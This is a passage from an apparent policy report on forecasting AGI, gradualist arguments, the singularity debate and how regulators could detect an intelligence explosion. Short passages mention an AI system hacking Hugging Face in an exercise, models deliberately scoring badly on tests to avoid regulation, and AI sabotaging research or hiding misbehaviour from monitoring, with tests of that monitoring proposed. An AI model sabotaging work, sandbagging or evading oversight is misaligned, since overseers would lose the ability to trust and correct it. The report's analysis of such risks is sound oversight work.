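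AI companies now publish their own forecasts. Sarma and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%, using its own interpretation of "powerful AI". It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said the prediction would have been better with a clearer definition and with intermediate predictions, which would have let outsiders check before the deadline whether it was on course.

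### Forecasts with known results

Probabilistic forecasters have made more predictions whose outcomes are now known, mostly about test scores a year or so ahead. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Most were junior people with some experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were more bullish than most. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

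| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
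| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts did well on benchmarks. Two were almost exact, AI scored well above two others, and it fell below the median forecast only on SWE-bench Verified. The Cybench forecast seems to have been far too low because many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

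The forecasters did much worse on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure that was several months old; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology as well. Their success in predicting AI test results therefore didn't extend to revenue or public concern, which governments have at least as much reason to care about.

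Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. These three forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three related questions are far too few to show that the respondents forecast poorly in general, but the weapons forecast was a serious miss. Epoch AI mentions a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake.

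Earlier forecasts underestimated AI progress in mathematics and general knowledge by a wider margin. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reprints a July 2022 comment in which Eli Lifland said he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MMLU tests expert knowledge in 57 subjects. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the level of human experts.

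AI's progress in mathematics has continued to surprise people. Ten months after the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's widely differing forecasts about AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. According to Li and colleagues, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, described the problem as apparently settled. If the panel's question counts this proof, an expert who said 30% has a Brier score of 0.49 or worse, and one who said 81% has a score of about 0.04.

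The annual State of AI Report offers a less informative record. It makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them itself. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if the partial ones count as half. The predictions don't come with probabilities, so nobody can say whether 48% is good, because a forecaster can raise a hit rate by predicting obvious things.

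### Does a good score on benchmarks carry over to AGI?

The 2025 survey gives little support for using how well people forecast benchmarks to decide whose AGI forecasts to trust. Over a year of benchmark results, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

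This is because people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI contrasts him with Lifland, and attributes much of their disagreement to how closely each thinks benchmarks track progress towards AGI. Both could correctly forecast next year's benchmark results and still not know which of them is right about when AGI will arrive.

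RE-Bench has the same weakness as METR's time-horizon tasks, since its problems are much tidier than real research. Test questions can also leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing MMLU answer options 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen some of the questions before.

All this shows that AGI forecasts are largely untested, not that they are wrong. Metaculus has been well calibrated on its settled questions, meaning that events to which it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. But those questions were mostly short-term and well specified. Hardly any forecasts of AGI itself have resolved. Good's is one of the few, because he set a deadline of the end of the twentieth century.

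### Dates that keep moving

Forecasters can learn from their own revisions before their predictions can be checked. In 2022, surveyed AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. A year later, in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the date was 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the same surveys. On Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 in five years, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Had nothing unexpected happened, it should have fallen only to about 45.

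Repeated revisions in one direction are a warning sign, because a calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict which way her next revision will go. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040 and expects next year's news to either raise this to 60% or lower it to 20%, with equal probability. The average is 40%, so her forecast is consistent. If she thought the rise was more likely than the fall, she should have started above 40%.

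By the same reasoning, a good forecaster may sometimes make large revisions but should not make them often. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, there is at most a one in ten chance that she will ever raise it to 50%. Otherwise the average of her future forecasts would be more than 5%.

Lifland's record is a useful example because he has been open about it. In 2021 his median forecast for AGI was 2060, and he then moved it to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been one in sixteen. The run is more striking because each year without AGI should by itself push the median slightly later. Lifland says he forgets exactly why he made two of these changes. He thinks one was at least partly due to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines, which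 is not much evidence about AI.

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they see new evidence, and keeping to 2060 after seeing GPT-4 would have been stubborn. Most of the revisions in the survey, on Metaculus and by individual forecasters also responded to the same few surprises, so they are closer to one observation than to a dozen independent ones, and even a well-calibrated group will sometimes meet a large surprise.

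This reply is right about each revision taken singly, but it does not rescue the original forecasts. If the evidence justified moving from 50 years to 5, then the earlier distribution probably gave too little weight to early dates, or forecasters reacted too slowly once the evidence began to arrive. More recent movements look healthier. Forethought notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's expectations have moved later and Erdil's earlier, as one would expect if both were paying attention. (Kokotajlo's have since moved earlier again.)

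The older literature also had the opposite problem of predicting AGI too early. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in historical predictions, which tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, though the dataset behind this finding is small. A government that relied on those predictions would have repeatedly prepared too early. One that adopted Metaculus's 2070 as a planning date in 2020 would have seen no reason to prepare. That date can't yet be judged wrong, but it was a bad guide because the same forecasters abandoned it within about five years.

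### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

*AI 2027* is an unusually good test because it contains dated numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025, and in its scenario AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo already had some standing as a forecaster because in a scenario he wrote in August 2021, he foresaw models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs, although by his team's own account he also got many things wrong.

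The authors' medians, already later than 2027, moved later still soon after publication. These are the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave AGI a 50% chance:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

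Several newspapers reported the last of these as a big retreat from 2027. As the AI Futures Project complained, they were comparing an old most likely year with new medians, and some attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The real change was about three years for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland, which was still substantial for nine months, particularly for anyone who had planned around the earlier dates.

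Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's first year. For each numerical prediction they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, so that a score of 0.5 means half the predicted pace. Overall they put progress at about 65% of that pace, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in. Some of the individual results were:

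- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- METR's time horizon for coding, at an 80% success rate, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

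The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The choice of categories seems reasonable, but they made it after the results were in, and they were grading their own predictions.

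They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace. As predicted, coding agents became much more autonomous, while personal assistants that book trips or order food struggled to find users. Some of these predictions were easy to get right, and the authors admit that one passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. The scenario was wrong about the race between companies. It put the leader 3 to 9 months ahead, but the authors estimated a lead of 0 to 2 months among the top American companies.

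If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But in April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November the whole team expected automated AI research in 2027.

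The November change reversed one of the most important grades. In February, AI's contribution to speeding up AI research was behind the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate that it was five months ahead. That calculation is at least as uncertain as METR's figure, and such a large acceleration had looked very unlikely under their own model in August. Either the model was badly wrong about the near future or the new estimate is too high.

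To the team's credit, they have revised their forecasts in both directions and kept the old numbers public. Still, within twenty months their expected dates moved about three years later and then most of the way back, a large shift for dates that were only a few years away to begin with. An official who read *AI 2027* in April 2025 and decided to have emergency plans ready by 2027 would have been about a year early according to the February grading, and just in time according to the November forecast. One who saw the January medians and put the work off until 2030 may have made the worse mistake.

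## Is there any threshold that matters, or only gradual change?

An official who plans around a date assumes that a particular event will happen then. Gradualists reject that assumption, whatever the date. Their best-known advocates are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, who made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy as those did. But they expect this to take decades, because a laboratory advance has little effect until many other people put it to use.

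### Why each step has its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into methods, applications and adoption. A language model is a method, and a coding tool built on it is an application. Adoption begins when programmers use the tool. Fast progress at one step does not guarantee fast progress at the next.

Developers build applications slowly when they have to learn from the real world and mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours, and losing those games did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let companies collect better data. But this took over two decades, because safety limited how much a company could expand its testing in each round. Much of the knowledge needed to make a useful product is also unwritten, so developers may have to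 learn it separately in each industry, or even each organisation.

Adoption is slowest where failures hurt people. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting a diagnosis the doctor had already made. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators have good reason to be careful.

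Ordinary offices can change faster, though not as fast as headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Even if AI had done all the work in those hours instantly, output per hour would have risen by less than 4%. People might use a better model more, but it would help only in the hours when they used it.

The main historical precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains took about forty years, because owners had to rebuild their factories around production lines and change how they hired, trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes. The comparison is imperfect because an electric motor could not help redesign the factory, whereas AI can write the software that connects it to a bank's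 old systems. This might shorten some delays, though probably not a ten-year clinical trial.

They suspect that methods have speed limits too, partly because researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades. But they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. This is the boldest part of their case, because it implies that an intelligence explosion inside an AI company would not by itself cause sudden change outside it.

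### Why a declaration of AGI would change little

A month later, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. It contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that a bomb had gone off, and because its use immediately affected the war and world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI.

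Nobody could be sure that AGI had arrived, because each kind of definition has a serious flaw:

- Some definitions depend on effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. No laboratory can test for this, because it depends partly on what society allows. However capable AI becomes, it cannot replace a medical researcher unless people let it run experiments on patients.
- Others depend on how a system works inside, for example whether it really understands cause and effect, which is very hard to observe.
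- Most depend on test scores, which developers can raise without making a system much more useful.

The immediate effects of a company announcing AGI would also be small. A hospital would still have to find out whether the system works on its own patients, and a regulator would know no more about the system's dangers than it had already learned from test results. Unless a law or contract attaches consequences to the term "AGI", the announcement would give nobody a reason to do anything they should not already have been doing.

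Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect sudden mass unemployment either. Once AI does a task cheaply, the task loses economic value, and people move to work that AI cannot yet do. If AGI is defined by "economically valuable work," the threshold would therefore keep moving further away as AI improved.

A more worrying possibility is that people lose control of AI once it reaches some level of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply by separating capability, the tasks a system can do, from power, its ability to change its surroundings. A model that writes excellent code is capable, but it gains power only if somebody lets it run that code on important machines. Since people decide whether to allow this, no level of capability makes a loss of control inevitable.

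The distinction is sound, but the conclusion depends on companies choosing well when they might profit from giving AI more freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market often punishes carelessness, noting that Cruise and Uber, which had weaker safety records in self-driving cars, fell behind Waymo. They concede that social media companies faced much less pressure because it is hard to trace social harms to a particular product. The market for AI agents could resemble either industry.

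Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, that AI researchers, too, should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. The two arguments fit together, because a target that nobody can recognise is little more useful to researchers than to legislators.

### Abilities that arrive in different years

AI's abilities are also very uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine a much better version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could search the web and use software tools. It would beat anyone at chess, because it could download a chess program, and it would meet some definitions of AGI. But it could not learn a new skill from experience without further training, and it would probably still fail badly at many real-world tasks. When they wrote, no company had released a useful AI agent for booking travel. Even within law,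 AI might sort requests by subject years before it could prepare a filing that required judgement about strategy. A legislature that asks when AI will reach human level therefore has to specify which tasks it means.

Narayanan has since applied this idea to the biggest milestones. In July 2026 he gave a keynote at a machine-learning conference, and the renamed newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published it as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He thinks people wrongly treat four kinds of progress as one sequence, in which the first automatically leads to the others.

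| Milestone | What stands in the way | Narayanan's view in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Research whose quality no one can check automatically | Possible in a laboratory, and could greatly improve speed and efficiency |
| Humanlike AI | Creativity, among other things | Still a very long way off |
| AI that transforms the economy | Reliability, unwritten knowledge, old software, regulation | Current models already have the potential, but adoption will take a couple of decades |
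| Superintelligence | Limits outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials | People who use AI can stay ahead of AI working alone |

His team's work on reliability supports the separation. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might fail at random on any of them. In the second case, a company that ran one task every working day would have only about one failure-free week in six. Over roughly two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

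Although none of these thresholds implies the others, reaching one could still make the others more likely. For example, automated research that made models much better would presumably also make them more reliable, and so bring some of the economic effects forward.

People can hold this view without being sceptical about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen said in 2025 that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it in o3. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), he still accepts that AI is very powerful but doubts that AGI is well defined, and sees "a continuum rather than a discrete point".

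### Where diffusion hardly matters

Slow diffusion hardly delays an AI company that uses its own systems for research. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that recursive self-improvement might cause some discontinuities, and they called for early warning systems. Narayanan gives this exception more prominence in his later keynote, where he defends the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones.

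In a comment on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan wrote that he expects no sudden change in most cognitive jobs even if AI does every task that people can specify, because people will still do the work between tasks that is hard to write down. But he thinks "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI builds its successor, could make people lose control of the technology. He considers this loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than the amount of computing a company uses.

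This departs from the view that no single event matters. The threshold he names, when people no longer make the main decisions in AI research, is also quite different from AGI. An inspector could investigate whether a company had crossed it by looking at how the company works, without deciding how intelligent the system is.

Attackers are another exception. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI, so for misuse they rely instead on the balance between attack and defence.

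Kapoor and Narayanan have some good evidence that defenders can keep up. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and although anyone could download them, they became core tools for defence. An attacker who wants to build a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to get. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to be smooth, and they worry about schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences.

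These replies concern how to respond to a dangerous ability, but they don't show that its arrival is unimportant. If a company's model first becomes able to break into common hospital software in March, and anyone can download an equally capable model by September, hospitals have six months to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves put the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months at most, so it is quite important to notice when the first model gains such an ability. Such a threshold is much narrower than AGI, and a country might cross a dozen of them in different years.

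### The edge of a cloud

Even if a boundary is vague, its two sides can be very different. In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord gives the example of hikers climbing towards a cloud. The mist thickens so gradually that they cannot say when they entered it, but at some point they are certainly inside it, and later certainly above it. The idea of the cloud is still useful because it helps them prepare. They rope themselves together for the poor visibility and bring cameras for the view from the top.

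Ord compares AGI to a cloud and superintelligence to the clear air above it. He thinks such concepts are most useful for planning from a distance, and much less useful at the boundary. AI may already be at the boundary of AGI. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the best current systems should count as AGI, and Ord would set the bar only a little higher.

Neither Ord nor the gradualists would advise a government to wait for an announcement, so they agree on more than it first appears, but they disagree about what would come afterwards. The threshold that matters to Ord is a change on the scale of civilisation, such as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose it because many plans need to produce results before such a change,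 which would probably disrupt any that take longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that these are several changes, which might be decades apart or never happen. The cloud analogy cannot settle this, because people have climbed above clouds but nobody has experienced superintelligence. It does show that a concept can be useful without a sharp boundary.

A vague threshold causes few problems when AI improves slowly, because policymakers can wait for the first signs of a crossing before they take precautions. When AI improves fast, they have to take precautions before those signs appear, and the vagueness becomes a serious problem. The argument about thresholds therefore depends partly on the argument about takeoff speed.

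A legislature can draw a line through a gradual change, as it does when it sets the age at which childhood legally ends. An age limit works because anyone can check a date of birth and few people can change it. AI test scores are much easier to manipulate, since a developer can train a model to do well on a test, or badly if a high score would bring regulation.

### How the case has held up in 2026

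The economic part of the gradualist case has held up best. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of Thompson's figures from May, economic growth in the United States had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. These are broad averages, so particular groups, such as people looking for a first job, could still have suffered losses. But the figures are strong evidence against the idea that AI had already made human labour unnecessary.

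Software engineering is a harder test, because engineers adopted AI early and it is very good at writing code. Narayanan says that coding and debugging were only about a third of the job before AI. AI has made that part faster, but engineers still have to decide what to build, and then test, maintain and take responsibility for it. If AI reduced the time for coding and debugging to zero and left the rest unchanged, engineers would finish their work only 1.5 times as fast.

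His evidence on other jobs is less clear. In the keynote, he says that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI translated almost as well as people nearly a decade ago. The original essay, however, listed translators among the few occupations that had already lost many jobs to AI. Both statements could be true if they describe different countries, or if one describes freelancers and the other employees, but translation is a weak example for either side.

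In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan still expects the wider transformation to unfold "over a period of decades, not months or years". The employment figures are consistent with his view, but they cannot show whether an intelligence explosion is near, because it would probably start inside AI companies.

Other parts of the case look weaker than they did in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events such as elections. Specialised AI forecasters already match or beat the best humans on traditional questions. This may not yet refute the prediction, which allowed people to work in teams and use simple tools, but human forecasters no longer look close to a limit that AI cannot pass.

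METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled also makes any limit on how fast methods can improve look less strict, even if people still direct the research. Narayanan's main remaining reason for doubting an explosion is that AI does much better on problems with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. He and Kapoor report in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that AI agents spent six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and that the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written the papers.

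The distinction between checkable and open-ended work may not last, either. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research is a lot like mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great surprising connections of human science, but later results make that harder to maintain, at least in mathematics. An AI research programme is harder to check than a proof, though, so Patel's comparison is a reason to expect faster progress but not yet evidence of it.

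### Had the singularity begun by October 2026?

Marcus wrote his July essay to rebut Altman and Musk, who had both said that the singularity was here. Three months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same claim as Altman and Musk to economists and central bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In the lecture, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he said that convincing evidence had appeared during the year. In his introduction to it, he writes slightly more cautiously of "the early stages of the singularity".

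Clark and Marcus use the word "singularity" differently. Clark means an acceleration across all of science and technology so large that people struggle to keep up. Marcus considers several other meanings and rejects each. Testing for a singularity would require a different observation under each meaning.

| Meaning of "singularity" | What would settle it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up science as a whole | Faster progress in many fields for several years | Clark gives early examples and expects the acceleration in coming years |
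| Technology grows beyond human control | People try to shut AI down and fail | Marcus says people could still shut it down if they wanted to |
| People merge with AI | Brain implants make people much more intelligent | Marcus thinks this could take decades or centuries |
| A machine far surpasses everyone at everything (Good) | A machine passes a broad set of expert tasks, and then much harder ones | Marcus counted at most two passes on a list of ten tasks |

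Clark's examples include solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate remotely. He adds that Anthropic's researchers write almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. These examples are good evidence that AI can contribute to research in several fields, but they do not measure how fast science as a whole is moving. A new drug candidate may still need ten or more years of trials. Clark therefore infers from what AI can now do that the singularity, as he defines it, has begun, but he is predicting most of the acceleration.

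Marcus's strongest point is that AI was far from Good's machine. He made his count before OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, so it may be out of date, but one proof would not make a machine superior at everything. His point about control is weaker. His example is an exercise in which OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, and he blames people for launching it without a physical firewall or the usual safeguards. The example shows that people could have prevented the attack, but also that AI can affect an outside company that never chose to adopt it.

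Both men could therefore be right, since AI might have started to speed up science while remaining worse than experts at much else. The word "begun" makes Clark's claim particularly hard to test, because no measurement in October could show what would follow. If discoveries multiply over the next five years, historians may well date the start to 2026. If they don't, the same proofs and drug candidates will look like the results of one impressive year.

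If a law had required AI companies to obtain a licence for every new model once the singularity had begun, a regulator might have cited Clark's speech to bring it into force the day after he gave it, and a company might have cited Marcus in its defence. A court would then have had to choose a definition, which is the legislature's job. If the court had waited for clear evidence of faster science, the licences would have come years after the models they were meant to cover. Company leaders would also have learned to avoid the word "singularity". Clark acknowledges that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it, and a law like this would discourage such candour.

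A law based on Narayanan's closed loop would avoid most of these problems. It could require a company to notify the regulator before AI designed and trained a successor without people making the main decisions. Clark and Marcus could agree on whether this had happened without agreeing about the singularity. But a company could keep one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed, so the law would have to say which decisions people must make and how much they must understand before making them.

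## Could anyone tell that an intelligence explosion had begun?

A law or emergency plan tied to a decisive point is useful only if somebody can recognise that point early enough to act. The smooth growth equations give an exact date, but real research advances unevenly. An observer would first see a run of quick discoveries, which could be the start of an explosion or just luck. Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer would need to tell the difference. Regulators have much worse data than this observer, although they can also look at who or what is doing the research.

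### A date that depends on luck

Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements, which they call ideas. Each idea multiplies A, the quality of AI software, by the same factor. Ideas arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to A^0.39, where 0.39 is p − 1 from the earlier worked example. If each idea adds 10% to A, it also raises the average rate of new ideas by 3.8%. The average wait is then 19 days for the first idea and shorter for each later one. The condition for an explosion is still that r is above 1.

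The date, however, is now a probability distribution. If each idea raises A by 10%, the singularity comes 17 months after full automation on average, with a 90% chance of falling between 13.4 and 21.0 months. If each idea doubles A, the average is 19 months and the 90% range is wider, from 9.7 to 31.9 months, because a few waits of random length make up most of the total.

As the date approaches, forecasts become more precise in absolute terms but not relative to the time left. This is because each new idea returns the process to its starting position, except that everything now happens slightly faster. If each idea raises A by 10%, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always about 14% of its average, compared with 37% if each idea doubles A. In the 10% case, the standard deviation is 2.3 months when 17 months remain on average, and a week when 1.7 months remain.

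This uncertainty would remain even if the observer knew every number in the model. Not knowing r adds much more uncertainty. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for r, based on one of Ho and Whitfill's ranges, that gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 produce enormously long waits.

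Planners should therefore compare the time a response takes with the current pace of progress rather than with a calendar date. Suppose a government needs a year to recruit and train inspectors, and wants a 95% chance of having them ready. If each idea doubles A, it must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government is already too late on the first day of full automation. If each idea raises A by 10%, it has about two months to start.

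### How long an ideal observer needs

The ideal observer has to decide whether ideas arrive at a constant average rate, so that A grows exponentially, or at a rate that has risen by 3.8% with every idea since the start. She knows the initial rate, records exactly when each idea arrives, and decides once, after a fixed number of ideas. She wants at most a 5% chance of being wrong, whichever is true.

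For small ideas, the number she needs is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

Here z is 1.645, the value for a 5% error rate, and ℓ, which measures how much each idea speeds up the next, is 0.39 × ln(1.1), or 0.0372. This gives 3.19 × 8.98 = 28.6, so she needs 29 ideas. She learns very little from the first few, because the expected waits are almost the same under both possibilities. Later ideas are much more informative, and the total evidence grows roughly as the cube of the number of ideas.

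On average, 29 ideas take 11.2 of the expected 17 months. By then A has grown by a factor of 1.1^29, or about 16, and ideas are arriving almost three times as fast as at the start. These figures are arithmetic on an approximate formula. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30 ideas, and the table shows how the result depends on the size of each idea. (The last column is the gain per idea compounded over the number of ideas.)

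| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time to decide | Average time left | Growth in A by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 3.6 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 17 times |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 512 times |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 100,000 times |

An explosion is therefore fairly easy to detect in time if it is made of many small improvements, but not if it is made of a few breakthroughs. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because the size of an idea is a free parameter in the model.

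A real observer would do worse. If she has to estimate the initial rate from the same data, she probably needs about 1.59 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. In the 10% example she would need 46 ideas, which would take 13.9 months and leave only 3.1 months. By then A would have grown about 80-fold.

She would not know how strong the acceleration was or when to start counting, either. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough to tell the two possibilities apart, because they could be almost identical. She would also be tempted to repeat the test after every idea, which makes a false alarm more likely. In twenty independent tests with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Her tests would overlap because they reuse the same data, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

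Ideas are also hard to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, and three were removed the next day because of a sign error. The remaining 719 clearly can't be counted as 719 equal improvements. A more basic problem is that the test allows for only two possibilities, when a temporary growth spurt could look like an explosion for months.

But this limit applies to an observer who sees only the pace of progress. Someone who can see AI taking over one research task after another also has evidence about the cause of an acceleration, and may not need to wait for progress to visibly speed up.

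### What to measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that could provide such evidence. Some measure whether AI could do research, and others measure how much research it already does or how well people can check its work. The table lists seven.

| Indicator | Possible sign of growing automation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Higher scores, especially at choosing ideas to test | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
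| Researchers' time | Less time on experiments, more on directing and reviewing AI | Company priorities may have changed |
| AI's role in major decisions | Staff adopt its advice on training runs almost unchanged | Staff may understate its role |
| Uses of computing power | A larger share runs AI systems inside the company | More efficient systems need less computing for the same work |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Computing costs grow faster than wages | Larger training runs have the same effect |
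| Number of researchers | The company needs fewer people | Staff may become more valuable, and more numerous, before full automation |
| AI permissions | AI may launch training runs without human approval | Human approval may be a formality |

No single row is enough. For example, growing use of AI in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI's work were also increasing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore also propose tracking defects, along with attempts by AI to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. A count of such attempts could be far too low, because a system that tries to hide misbehaviour may succeed. A company can partly check for this by instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled copy of its working environment and measuring how often the company's monitoring catches it.

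Most of the indicators lag because they measure automation that has already happened. They could also miss the most important step. Suppose AI does 95% of the research work and people only choose its direction. The remaining 5% limits the speed-up to 20 times. When AI learns to choose the direction too, the indicator rises by just five percentage points, but the limit disappears. So a policymaker who sees a high but stable level of automation, with little acceleration, shouldn't conclude that the danger has passed.

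### Who holds the data

Nearly all this information is inside AI companies. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers from public profiles, and some computing use from spending, but they cannot see who decided to start a training run. Chan, Winter and colleagues, in the September paper on intelligence explosions, recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports to public authorities and independent auditors. The reports would cover three subjects:

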